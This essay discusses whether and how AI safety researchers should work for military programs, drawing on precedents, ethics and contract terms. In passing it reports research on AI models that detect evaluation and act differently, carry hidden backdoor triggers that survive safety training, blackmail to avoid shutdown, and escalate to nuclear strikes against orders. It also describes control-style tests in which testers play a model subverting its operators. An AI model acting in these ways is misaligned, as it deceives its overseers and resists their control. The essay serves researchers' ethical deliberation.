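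Military work also calls for behavior that AI companies usually train out of their models. According to the paper, companies try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, while a military model may need to withhold secrets, deceive an enemy or help use force. The paper's goal is a model that does these things only when authorized. Building such a model would be a considerable technical achievement, but its value to everyone else would depend on who authorized its actions.

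CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing attempts" by a model among the possible signs of misalignment. The worry is reasonable, since a model that sees only part of an operation could misunderstand it and expose a secret for no good reason. But employees who refuse an order or report an abuse, as Michael Gelles did over Guantanamo, have always given organizations run by people some protection against misconduct. That protection gets weaker if models take over more of the work and never object, so an alignment researcher who trains a model not to whistleblow inappropriately may also remove a check on abuse.

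Chemical defense is a closer parallel here than ethnography. The Edgewood researchers were trying to protect American troops with antidotes and better equipment. But an army with good masks and antidotes can also use gas with less risk to itself, and nobody could tell from the antidote alone which purpose it would serve. To judge that, a researcher had to look at her government's policy, since her duty to the volunteers didn't answer the question.

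General alignment research has no identifiable victim, but some later stages of the work do. If a researcher adapts her general method to make one unit's model follow its targeting orders more reliably, she can usually find out where the unit operates and what happens to people there. She is then in much the same position as an ethnographer writing for the officers who plan raids.

### When the evaluator can't say yes

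A researcher who evaluates models for a military agency knows that her employer wants to use them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in a CNAS paper, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The CNAS paper describes this urgency as appropriate, so its warnings come from people who want military AI to succeed.

Many of those warnings concern faults that an ordinary test would miss. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of an obstacle course, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. An evaluator using only the original courses would have given it a perfect score. Software that picks out hostile vehicles could make the same kind of mistake if every hostile truck in its training images was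 on a dirt road.

A smarter version usually helps when a system is merely weak, so a commander might offer the next version as the answer. But if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, a more capable version may just get better at finding them, according to the paper.

Some models also recognize when they are being tested. In certain tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed awareness that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more. So a clean result may show how a model behaves when it recognizes that it might be in a test.

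Hidden triggers are even harder to find. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they encountered a particular cue, and then to act harmfully. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the behavior. To rule out such a trigger, an evaluator would want to know how the developer trained the model, but the developer may regard that information as a trade secret.

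Even an accurate report can make cheating harder to catch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they reason about cheating or deceiving the user. If the agency rejects any model whose reasoning looks bad, developers have an incentive to train models not to write it down. The models may still cheat, and the next evaluator would lose one of the best ways to catch them. So the evaluator needs to report the bad reasoning and also persuade her employer not to punish the developer for letting her see it.

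An evaluator also has to be fair to the model. In one set of experiments, leading models often blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS acknowledges that critics found the setting unrealistic and that misbehavior in actual use had so far been less severe. An evaluator who left out these caveats to frighten a reckless commander would also be misreporting.

An alignment researcher might honestly conclude that the model passed every test and that she still can't vouch for it. This is much harder to defend in a meeting than a failure rate. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch couldn't prove that it was unsafe either. A superior who wants to go ahead can treat her doubt as a lack of evidence against the system.

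The paper covers tests and says little about the careers of the people who run them, so the case for expecting pressure on them comes mainly from older examples. TRW fired Nira Schwartz, and the consultation team at Guantanamo helped list harsh interrogation methods while warning against them.

An evaluator has one advantage over the Guantanamo team, which is that her warnings often serve her employer's interests as well as her conscience. A commander usually needs his software to work, and his own soldiers may die if it doesn't. Her conscience and her employer's interests conflict more when the software endangers only foreign civilians. An officer who counts only his own losses might consider a system successful if it never misses an enemy, even if it often mistakes farmers for fighters.

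CNAS also proposes a test that would give her something firmer to report. Testers would assume that the model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards catch it, rather than try to judge whether it is trustworthy. They could play the part of the model, with the same access to email and code, and try to do damage without getting caught. A commander can understand a result like "We got past your safeguards four times in ten," and other testers can repeat the test.

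The paper also recommends that agencies buy from at least two developers and encourage independent evaluators. It notes that the defense law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing them before purchase. An evaluator can cite demanding standards when someone pressures her, but her employer can cite weak ones against her.

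### Trust abroad

The board of the American Anthropological Association feared in 2007 that the Human Terrain System would endanger anthropologists outside the program, but it gave no example of this happening. There is no good evidence on whether military ties have made people in other countries trust AI safety researchers less.

Part of the anthropologists' fear doesn't apply to alignment research. A fieldworker lives among people who might take her for a spy, and she can't do her research if they stop talking to her. An alignment researcher in London or San Francisco rarely depends on strangers' trust. If she publishes a method, a colleague in Beijing can try it on his own model without trusting her.

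Trust matters more when nobody else can repeat the work. When CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder how hard CAISI had looked for the same weakness in American models. The problem would be worse if one government wanted to warn another about a dangerous model but had to keep the test secret. But military ties don't always rule out trust. Many of the American and Soviet scientists who discussed missile defense during the Cold War advised their governments, and those connections probably helped make the talks worthwhile.

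The closest thing to evidence comes from the radiation committee, which concluded that distrust may have been the greatest harm of the government's experiments and secret releases of radiation. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed. The committee was writing about Americans' trust in their own government, and it did not measure that trust. But it blamed concealment, which suggests that a safety researcher who is open about military funding risks less than one whose foreign colleagues find out about it later. A survey could test this by asking researchers in China or India whether they would work with someone who had declared such funding.

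## Should a safety researcher join, stay out or leave?

A safety researcher first has to decide whether to take a military-funded job. Philosophers often start with Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but has many reasons to accept a job researching them. His family needs the money, and his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work. The older chemist who offers to help him get the job isn't keen on such weapons either. He wants George in the post partly because the likely alternative, a chemist with no scruples about the work, alarms him.

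### What George would give up

The older chemist judges the choice only by its results, as a consequentialist would. By that standard, George should accept, because the weapons would advance more slowly and his family would have a decent income, whereas his children would continue to suffer if he refused.

Williams agreed in 1973 that utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, would find this obvious. He objected to an underlying assumption that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he called negative responsibility. He thought instead that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does" (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*). George has made opposition to these weapons part of who he is. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans mean that holding to it would lead to a worse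 outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the unity between a person's convictions and actions.

Williams accepted that people may sometimes have to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his companion case, an army captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, though not obviously right. He wondered whether it matters that the prisoners are standing in front of Jim, while George's victims are hypothetical.

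A consequentialist can reply that any sensible morality asks people to set their commitments aside in an emergency. If the keener chemist's work could kill thousands, George's sense of himself seems unimportant by comparison. But Peter Railton argued in a 1984 article that a consequentialist need not calculate before every decision. People with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime, so a consequentialist can have them as long as she would give them up if they did more harm than good. On this view George might be right to refuse, because a chemist willing to drop his principles for a worthwhile job may also take harmful ones.

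Williams's argument supports a researcher's refusal if her deepest commitment is to have nothing to do with weapons. But many safety researchers care most about preventing AI disasters. If that commitment leads one of them to test a military model, integrity in Williams's sense gives her no reason to refuse.

### Would someone worse take the job?

Williams stipulates that a rival will take the job if George declines it. A real applicant can't be as certain, because she usually hears "someone worse would do it" from a person who wants to hire her.

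Suppose an agency needs someone to test the AI models it will buy next year, which have ten serious faults between them. A safety researcher offered the job would find eight and report them all, even under pressure. Her contribution depends on who would take the job if she turned it down.

| Next candidate | Faults found | Faults reported under pressure | What the researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
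| Equally skilled, but gives way to superiors | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Equally honest, but less skilled | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Equally honest and more skilled | 9 | 9 | −1 |

If she thinks the three candidates are equally likely, she can expect to add a little over two reported faults. If she could get three similar faults fixed by working at a university, she would do more good there. She also has to judge herself correctly, because if a few years of pressure wore her down until she reported only four faults, the agency would on average have been better off with one of the others. The numbers are invented, and some faults matter far more than others. Still, people who use the replaceability argument often skip these steps and compare themselves with the worst rival they can imagine.

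If a job does harm, being good at it is a reason to stay out. George can help only by being worse at weapons research than his rival, so the older chemist is in effect asking him to take a salary for work that both of them hope will go slowly. George would have to mislead his employer about his effort or let his standards slip, and either would violate professional integrity. A tester doesn't have this problem, because she does good by doing her job well.

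Replaceability arguments can also make ten candidates willing to join a program they all dislike, because each expects one of the others to accept if they refuse. If they could trust one another to refuse, the agency might have to offer better terms. The anthropologists' pledge against counterinsurgency work was an attempt to build that trust, but the army found other recruits.

### How much of the wrong is hers?

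A researcher may improve a program and still help someone else do wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin study this problem in humanitarian work, including that of aid agencies working in refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. They hold that contributing to another person's wrong is itself wrong, but may still be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve a greater good.

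*On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short précis of the book, distinguishes complicity from committing a wrong together. When a gang robs a bank, every member is fully responsible, including the driver. A complicit person makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Someone who only looks away, without affecting what happens, may deserve criticism but isn't complicit.

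*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, applies these distinctions to technology. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others do with it, though she may not deserve blame. Consultants are full partners in the wrong if they customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people.

The summary also sets out the book's formula for blame:

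Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the person's contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it came to the harm and whether she could reverse it. S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is her responsibility, which depends on whether she acted freely, knew she was contributing and knew it was wrong.

Suppose an agency illegally tracks dissidents, a wrong with a badness of 10. An engineer knowingly adapts a model for the task. She is fully responsible (R = 1), her contribution is 0.5, and she doesn't share the agency's purpose, so her blame is 5. A colleague published the general training method years earlier and could barely foresee this use. Her responsibility is 0.2 and her contribution is 0.05, so her blame is 0.1. A technician whom the agency forces to help at gunpoint has no responsibility (R = 0) and therefore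 no blame.

Nobody can measure these quantities. Badness is also missing from the second half of the formula, so sharing a thief's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless S already reflects how bad the purpose is. The formula still helps in checking excuses. For example, the engineer can't clear herself by saying that she never wanted anyone to track dissidents. Compartmented work lowers R by keeping people ignorant, but Lepora and Goodin also count what a person should have known, so ignorance doesn't excuse a researcher who suspects the purpose and avoids asking.

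Their best-known example of justified complicity is Oskar Schindler, who kept company with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* warns that some readers will find this approach too permissive. But Lepora and Goodin also want people to recognize early, while they can still leave easily, that their complicity needs justification.

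If a program is legitimate defense and its methods are acceptable, a researcher who works on it isn't complicit in any wrong. She can't use the formula to determine whether a program meets those conditions.

### The case for joining

People who favor joining argue that a country can legitimately defend itself and its allies, including with AI. They also argue that AI systems kill fewer people by mistake when they work as intended, and that safety researchers know how to find faults in these systems, so at least some researchers should help. A person can accept this argument and still refuse to support a particular war.

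Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a near-disaster in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missiles. A researcher who can show beforehand when a system will fail makes it less likely that preventing a disaster will depend on one officer's judgment.

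Researchers have also tested how language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in 2024 and found that all of them tended to escalate and that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues reported similar behavior in twelve newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's orders. These were only games, and the models are far behind those available in late 2026. A government that wants to know how its current models would behave needs someone who can run such tests on them and interpret the results.

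A government that relied only on safety teams inside AI companies would probably share their blind spots. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving argues that these teams pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He also found that AISI's success gave it more freedom within the government. AISI is a civilian institute, so his experience supports joining a government testing body more than joining a weapons program.

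Making military software more reliable may not reduce accidents, because the army may then use it more. A commander who would have left unreliable software at the base may take the improved version on patrol. If a researcher halves the rate of mistakes and the army then uses the software three times as often, the total number of mistakes rises by half. She needs some idea of how much the army will use the system before she can say that her work saves lives.

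### Does safety work lower the standard?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI safety work has helped weaken the standards for military systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which ones society would accept.

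Safety engineers work to numerical limits on how often a system may fail. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have adopted the language of safety engineering without committing to such limits.

One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is the "safety case", which traditionally means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used safety cases to help set the safety target. Companies also proposed to show that their models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West object to general tests for a similar reason. They argue that a model's score on general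 puzzles can't show that it is fit to help choose military targets, and they compare this with aviation, where authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements.

One worry is that familiar terms will mislead officials into approving a weapon whose risks they are supposed to manage. If so, a safety researcher could do harm while working honestly, because her reputation would make a weak test look respectable.

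Their evidence about language is good, since anyone can compare the companies' documents with the older standards. They have less evidence about the consequences. They criticize a Pentagon task force and AISI for testing general capabilities, but they don't show that a commander fielded a system he would otherwise have rejected. They are also generous to the nuclear era, when the American government let uranium miners breathe dangerous amounts of radon.

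Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established standards for each specific use, and somebody has to test whether it does. They don't ask safety researchers to stay out of military work. Their argument is a good reason to refuse a job running general tests that an agency will present as proof of safety, but not a reason to refuse to test a particular system against a limit that accountable officials have already set.

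### Working on arms control

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help governments limit military AI and check that rivals keep their promises. A researcher who would never improve a weapon could take on this work, and so could one who thinks her country needs military AI.

Nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model won't escalate a war. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power used for military AI, which is easier to measure, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how closely computing power tracks the danger. Governments would also have to agree on how much of a model's code, training data and records inspectors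 could see.

The two researchers raise serious objections to their own proposal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research can be used for medicine or weapons. Military software may be even harder to inspect, and a country that opens its systems to a rival may reveal how to defeat them. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That may be true, but it doesn't make an agreement more likely, and a researcher could spend ten years on a tool that no government ever uses.

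The test ban is a reason to take that chance, because experts began working out how to detect nuclear tests five years before Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to ban most of them. But working on arms control may not keep a researcher out of national security programs. Fujimoto and Benz work at a laboratory of the Department of Energy, which is also responsible for America's nuclear weapons. A researcher who designs inspections may also need a security clearance to learn what inspectors should look for.

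### Speaking up and leaving

Many people join or stay because they expect to have more influence from inside. That requires officials to listen and insiders to speak up when it matters. Michael Gelles spoke up at Guantanamo and Henry Stimson did over Kyoto, but Gelles reported through a separate chain of command and Stimson outranked the general he opposed. The Pentagon built the sensor barrier that JASON's scientists proposed but continued the bombing that many of them wanted to end. The dissenters on the PENS task force accepted its report, and Demis Hassabis's position at Google did not lead to binding limits in the company's contract. Being inside seems to help mainly when the insider has independent authority or the decision-maker is still undecided.

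Thomson (1968), who worked on East Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, explained in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* why insiders often keep quiet. Officials who doubted the war held back to keep their influence for a later, more important argument. He called this the effectiveness trap. Each silence can be sensible, but an official who always waits for a better moment has no influence.

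In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman analyzed the choice between leaving an organization, which he called "exit", and trying to change it by speaking up, which he called "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave and, unless it is blind, more willing to speak up. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a Tufts University summary, notes that exit frees a person from further complicity and can also signal that something is wrong. But exit can weaken voice. When the parents who care most move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. A safety team could similarly lose its best critics if they leave.

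A credible threat to leave can give a researcher more influence. Suppose she wants better tests, which would delay a project by one month, and replacing her would delay it by six. If her manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will quit if he refuses, the expected delay from refusing is 0.6 months, so he refuses. At 50 percent, the expected delay is three months, and he has good reason to agree.

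A researcher's threat to resign is more believable if she has savings, another job offer or colleagues who would leave with her. Her manager must also believe that she will stay if he agrees to her request, because otherwise he gains nothing by agreeing. If he refuses and she stays anyway, he will take her next threat less seriously. If she does leave, people need to know why. Joseph Rotblat agreed to give his colleagues a reason for leaving Los Alamos that wasn't his real one, so his departure had little chance of influencing them.

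Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limits on exit can encourage people to act together, and disagrees with scholars who have concluded from Hirschman's work that only people who can leave easily have power. A government researcher who can't easily find similar work elsewhere may therefore do better by organizing with colleagues than by threatening to quit alone.

### A task, a program or an employer

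She may also be able to refuse part of the work. If an agency asks her to certify a model for use under conditions she never tested, she can refuse that task and continue with the rest. Some Human Terrain teams did this when they turned down requests to help with targeting. Refusing one task makes sense when she objects to a single act, especially one that breaks a professional standard, because she can give a reason that doesn't depend on her politics. But a colleague may do the task instead, and the rest of her work may still support the project.

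Refusing to join a program makes more sense when the objection applies to everything it does. If an anthropologist thought that villagers could never freely refuse an interview in front of soldiers, changing one interview would not have resolved her objection to the Human Terrain System. She could have stayed out of that program and still taught at a military college. Similarly, an AI researcher who objects to a surveillance program might ask to transfer to a project that defends hospitals from cyberattacks.

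A researcher gives up the most by leaving. Leaving makes sense when she no longer trusts what her superiors tell her, or when she can't separate her work from the use she objects to. The second problem is common at companies that sell one general model to everybody. An engineer who improves the model for students also improves it for the Pentagon, so she can't refuse only the military part. This is one reason Alex Turner argued that colleagues who had pledged never to support autonomous weapons should explain publicly why they were staying at Google, say that they no longer held to the pledge, or leave. Even if an engineer quits, the company keeps the improvements she has already made.

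## What can be settled before the work begins?

A researcher who decides to join a national security program has the best chance of negotiating her terms before she signs anything. Afterward, she will have a clearance to lose and a secrecy agreement that limits whom she can ask for advice. In 2007, a commission advising American anthropologists on military work told them to raise ethical problems before accepting a job and to negotiate openness before starting research (Peacock et al.).

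### Who pays, who benefits and who doesn't know

Kerry Fosher's table for the commission lists eleven features. Several are plain facts, such as who sponsors the work, who employs the anthropologist, where the material comes from and who is studied. Two concern purpose. One is the intended beneficiary, and the other is the intent, which can range from reducing the chance of violence to helping the United States harm or destabilize a group. Three more concern concealment, and record who doesn't know about the sponsor, the results or the beneficiary.

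Changing one feature can change the ethics of the whole job. An anthropologist who helps an army unit get along with the State Department is studying the people who hired her. If the same unit asks her to explain the local population, she is studying people who may not have agreed to be studied. Fosher noted that her table doesn't settle whether anyone should work within a flawed system.

The commission also advised individuals to tell everyone involved who they are and who will get the information, avoid doing harm, work out to whom they owe their first duty, and publish as much as they can. It said they should treat a sponsor as "suspect (or dreadfully naïve)" if the sponsor wouldn't let an ethics board see the research plan.

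The table needs two changes for AI. Fosher listed what outsiders don't know, but an AI researcher may not know who uses her work either, so the table should include what the job hides from her. It should also show who can stop the system once it is in use. Here it is for a tester at a public institute like AISI and for an alignment researcher who adjusts a company's model for a classified military network:

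| | Tester at a public institute | Alignment researcher on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A civilian department | A military agency |
| Employer | The same department | An AI company |
| Material | Companies' models, often before release | Her company's model, perhaps with examples of military tasks |
| Type of work | Finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Changing what the model will do and refuse |
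| People at risk | Anyone a misused model could hurt | Soldiers who rely on the model, and people they watch or attack |
| Beneficiary | Ministers, the company and the public | Military units and the company |
| What outsiders don't know | How the successful attacks worked, and the company's secrets | Most of the work and its results |
| What she doesn't know | How the company trained the model | Which units use it, for what, and how often it fails |
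| Who can stop the system | Usually the company | The military |
| Intent | To find dangers before criminals or enemies do | To make the model reliable for missions she may never see |

Much less about the tester's job is hidden. Her main worry is that an official will use a clean result to justify a decision he has already made. The commission quoted Alexander Leighton, who did social research for the American government in the Second World War and concluded that administrators use social science as a drunk uses a lamppost, for support rather than light.

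The alignment researcher might be doing just as much good, for example by stopping a model from inventing intelligence reports, but she can't tell from inside her job. Before she accepts, she should ask the agency to fill in the row on what she doesn't know, and find out which answers it will give her once she has a clearance.

### Terms worth having in writing

Scope of use comes first, because the other terms depend on what the work is for. If JASON's scientists had asked the Pentagon to agree that their sensor barrier would replace the bombing of North Vietnam, the Pentagon might have refused, but they would have known that before designing anything. An agency can limit a researcher's own duties, for example by agreeing that she will test targeting software but not help choose targets. Limits on the use of a whole model are much harder to get now that Pentagon policy requires "any lawful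 use" terms. OpenAI did obtain a clause on domestic surveillance, but Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that many experts doubt it will work.

The people who use the system also need to know its limits. After an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, officials told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied too much on the AI in Palantir's Maven system when choosing targets, and that some had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of that information, but that users often understand a tool differently from what the contract says. The campaign group Drone Wars relays this reporting in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. A researcher could ask the agency to include the limits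 in users' training and display them on their screens.

After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence. Its engineers might have seen the need earlier if they had received regular reports on how officers were using the system, which is why researchers should have access to results after deployment and why it makes sense to ask for it. An agency can give a cleared researcher monthly error counts without places or names. It can't give secret results to someone without a clearance, and it is unlikely to connect a classified network to the researcher's company servers.

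The agreement should list what the researcher can write about, such as general methods and tests on public models, and name a reviewer and a deadline for the review. The deadline matters because review can be slow; Melvin Goodman waited eleven months. An agency can promise to send a manuscript to a senior official if its review is late, but it can't exempt someone who has seen compartmented intelligence from prepublication review. Peacock and colleagues were encouraged that many anthropologists in classified and corporate jobs still managed to publish.

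Giving researchers a right to record dissent takes an agency very little effort. The agency would attach a signed disagreement to any report it concerns, classified at the same level, and confirm that the decision-maker received both. Under that rule, General Groves could not have held Szilard's petition until it was too late, and the three dissenters on the psychologists' task force could have put their objections in its report instead of accepting all of it. But no agency can promise that a later official won't use a dissent against the researcher who wrote it, as the government's lawyer used Oppenheimer's against him.

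An ethics review would have required the Human Terrain System's staff to explain how a villager could refuse an interview. The federal rules on human research exempt military operations, but an agency can send a project to a review board anyway. For the software that fails in dust, the board could review the plan for collecting soldiers' logs and ask when the soldiers will hear about the faults. Its members would need clearances, and some should come from outside the agency.

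A researcher also needs someone outside the organization, named in advance, with whom she can share her findings. OpenAI and the three researchers it fired still disagree about what the researchers were allowed to tell METR, an outside evaluator. A written list of who could receive what information would have given both sides a record to consult. A company can agree to such a list. An agency can name its inspector general and congressional staff with clearances, but it can't let her take classified results to an evaluator without one.

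The last term to settle is the researcher's right to decline tasks. The agreement should define her duties clearly enough that she can cite it when she refuses a task. Some Human Terrain teams could do this, but the psychologists at Guantanamo could not. A company can let researchers refuse military projects and move to other work, as DeepMind's staff have asked Google to do. A civilian agency can promise to try to reassign someone, but a serving officer can't negotiate an exemption from the duty to obey lawful orders.

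None of these terms protects a researcher's clearance, because judges rarely examine why an agency withdrew it. Her employer could promise unclassified work or six months' pay if she loses her clearance after raising a concern. A junior applicant probably won't get all of these terms, and an agency may prefer someone who asks for fewer, but she can still learn a lot from which ones it refuses.

### Turner's framework

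Alex Turner tried to settle such terms for a whole company. He sent a draft to Google's leaders and has since published a version that any AI company could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The first of its two standards requires a person to make an independent judgment about each use of force. A system that recommends targets faster than anyone can assess them would fail this standard, even if an officer approves every one. Defenses against incoming missiles are exempt.

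The second standard forbids using AI to profile people from bulk data, including data bought from brokers, unless investigators already have specific reasons to look at each person. Inside the United States, they would also need a judge's approval. The rules are looser abroad, especially in war zones.

Any use that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run where the company can monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. Networks with no connection to the company would get only narrow models, for jobs such as translation. Engineers would remove the models' other abilities, and the licenses would expire after a year.

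A review body of seven would check contracts against the standards. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that handle government work, and one from another field, such as the law of war. They would have ten business days to review a risky contract, and could take ten more. If they found that the contract broke a standard, the chief scientist or chief executive could still go ahead with it but would have to explain why in writing. Each year the AI staff would learn how many times this had happened.

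Suppose the body reviews forty contracts and objects to three, and the chief executive overrides all three objections. Staff would see the number three in the annual report. An engineer could ask whether her own project complies, and if it were one of the three, the company couldn't make her keep working on it. This right to refuse is the framework's best idea, because she could cite the company's own standard and wouldn't have to defend her politics.

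Turner also argues that adopting it is in companies' own interest, because a record of careful reviews would give them a better defense if someone sued them over their AI. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor that had worked at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, although the company argued that it had acted under government direction.

But the body could not block a contract. It would have a real veto only over changes to the monitoring system. The chief scientist would choose all seven members and could remove any of them by giving the others a written reason. If the chief scientist left the company, as Jeff Dean has since left Google, the body's chair would take over those powers. But one bad set of appointments could weaken the body for years.

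Its findings would also be secret. A company lawyer would sit in on every discussion so that the company could claim legal privilege, which only the company could waive. The company could then show a court the reviews that made it look careful and withhold the rest. The claim of privilege might also fail, since privilege protects legal advice and doesn't cover every meeting a lawyer attends.

Classified contracts are the hardest problem. Only two or three members would have top secret clearances, and they would write unclassified summaries for the others. Turner treats these summaries as the company's own work, which the government can't classify. That is doubtful, because a summary of secret facts can also be secret, whoever writes it. He does provide for an outside lawyer if the government objects, and a member wouldn't have to speak if that lawyer confirmed a credible legal risk.

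Turner included some provisions he expected to trade away, among them the body's right to take a dispute to the company's board. If Google had accepted the framework without that right, the body could not have taken a dispute above the chief executive.

### Two codes for computing

Computing researchers already have two large professional bodies with codes of ethics: the Association for Computing Machinery, whose current code is ACM (2018), and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

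| | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Avoid it; if a system causes harm on purpose, make sure the harm is ethically justified and as small as possible | Put the safety, health and welfare of the public first |
| Confidentiality | Keep secrets, unless they are evidence that someone broke the law, an organization's rules or the code | No specific rule |
| Reporting | Report signs of danger, and consider whistleblowing if leaders don't act | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public |
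| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | Expulsion |

The ACM code of ethics allows a member to build a weapon if she can justify the harm, but it doesn't define what would justify it, so two members could disagree about whether to build the same missile and both comply. The code is more useful to a tester because it requires her to tell the appropriate people about a system's limitations, to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, and to reassess a system often if nobody can reliably predict its dangers. She could cite that last rule to a commander who wants permanent approval for a system.

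The two codes differ on how to disclose a secret fault. The ACM code allows a researcher to reveal evidence of wrongdoing only to appropriate authorities, which fits a report to an inspector general. The IEEE code requires prompt disclosure but doesn't specify to whom. If she read that as a duty to warn the public, she would have to break the law to follow it.

Both bodies can punish members. ACM normally wants a complaint within 180 days, and if a case reaches its full council, three quarters of the council must agree on a penalty. ACM can decline a case in which another organization has a greater interest, so it would probably leave a classified project to the government. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision of ACM's code, says in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM disciplined or expelled some members under the previous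 code, but "It didn't happen a lot."

IEEE's bylaws also provide for suspension and censure (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's board announced in its *Notice to Membership* (2023) that it had suspended a member for five years under the code's rule against harassment. A hearing board can question witnesses to harassment, but it could not see the results of a secret weapons test.

### What could an AI safety association do?

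An association for AI safety researchers would have no more power over licenses than ACM or IEEE, but it could still help its members bargain by publishing a standard set of terms like those above. An applicant who asked for a right to record dissent could then show that her profession recommends it, which would make the request harder to dismiss as a personal quirk.

Job advertisements would be a good place to start. The anthropologists' commission proposed a committee of three to review advertisements from security agencies. The committee could print an advertisement or list only the employer's contact details, and would advise readers to check the code of ethics either way. The Latin American Studies Association went further in 1983 and refused advertisements for military or intelligence jobs in any country. An AI association could ask employers to fill in Fosher's table and print which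 entries they left blank. Employers could advertise elsewhere, but applicants would know what to ask them.

Members also need someone to talk to. IEEE ran an ethics hotline from August 1996 to August 1997. Stephen Unger, who chaired the committee in charge of it, recalls one or two contacts a week. One engineer had found that a misplaced valve on his company's respirator could expose babies to dangerous pressure in the lungs. IEEE's lawyers worried about lawsuits, and its executive committee closed the hotline. Unger then learned that the accountants' institute answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year without any resulting lawsuits. Insurers offered IEEE a million dollars of coverage for about $5,000 a year. A task force recommended reopening the hotline, but the executive committee refused. Unger is defending his own project, but the legal worry seems weak given his figures.

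Unlike IEEE's hotline, an AI hotline would be limited by secrecy. An adviser without a clearance can't hear classified information, so he can help most before the researcher signs. The association could also keep a list of lawyers with clearances.

The best precedent for members who lose their jobs is from the 1970s, when BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers* describes how IEEE argued in court that an engineer's contract implies a duty to work ethically, so firing someone for meeting that duty is unlawful. The case ended in a settlement. But in its three main cases of this kind, IEEE stepped in only after the engineers had lost their jobs, according to *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a document on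 the engineering history site ETHW.

Unger's committee also planned a support fund financed by members' donations. The plan stalled because of concern about IEEE's tax status, although the American Association of University Professors had run a similar fund for over 40 years. Many AI researchers at companies are well paid and may need money less than they need a lawyer to review their confidentiality agreements, but a government tester might need both.

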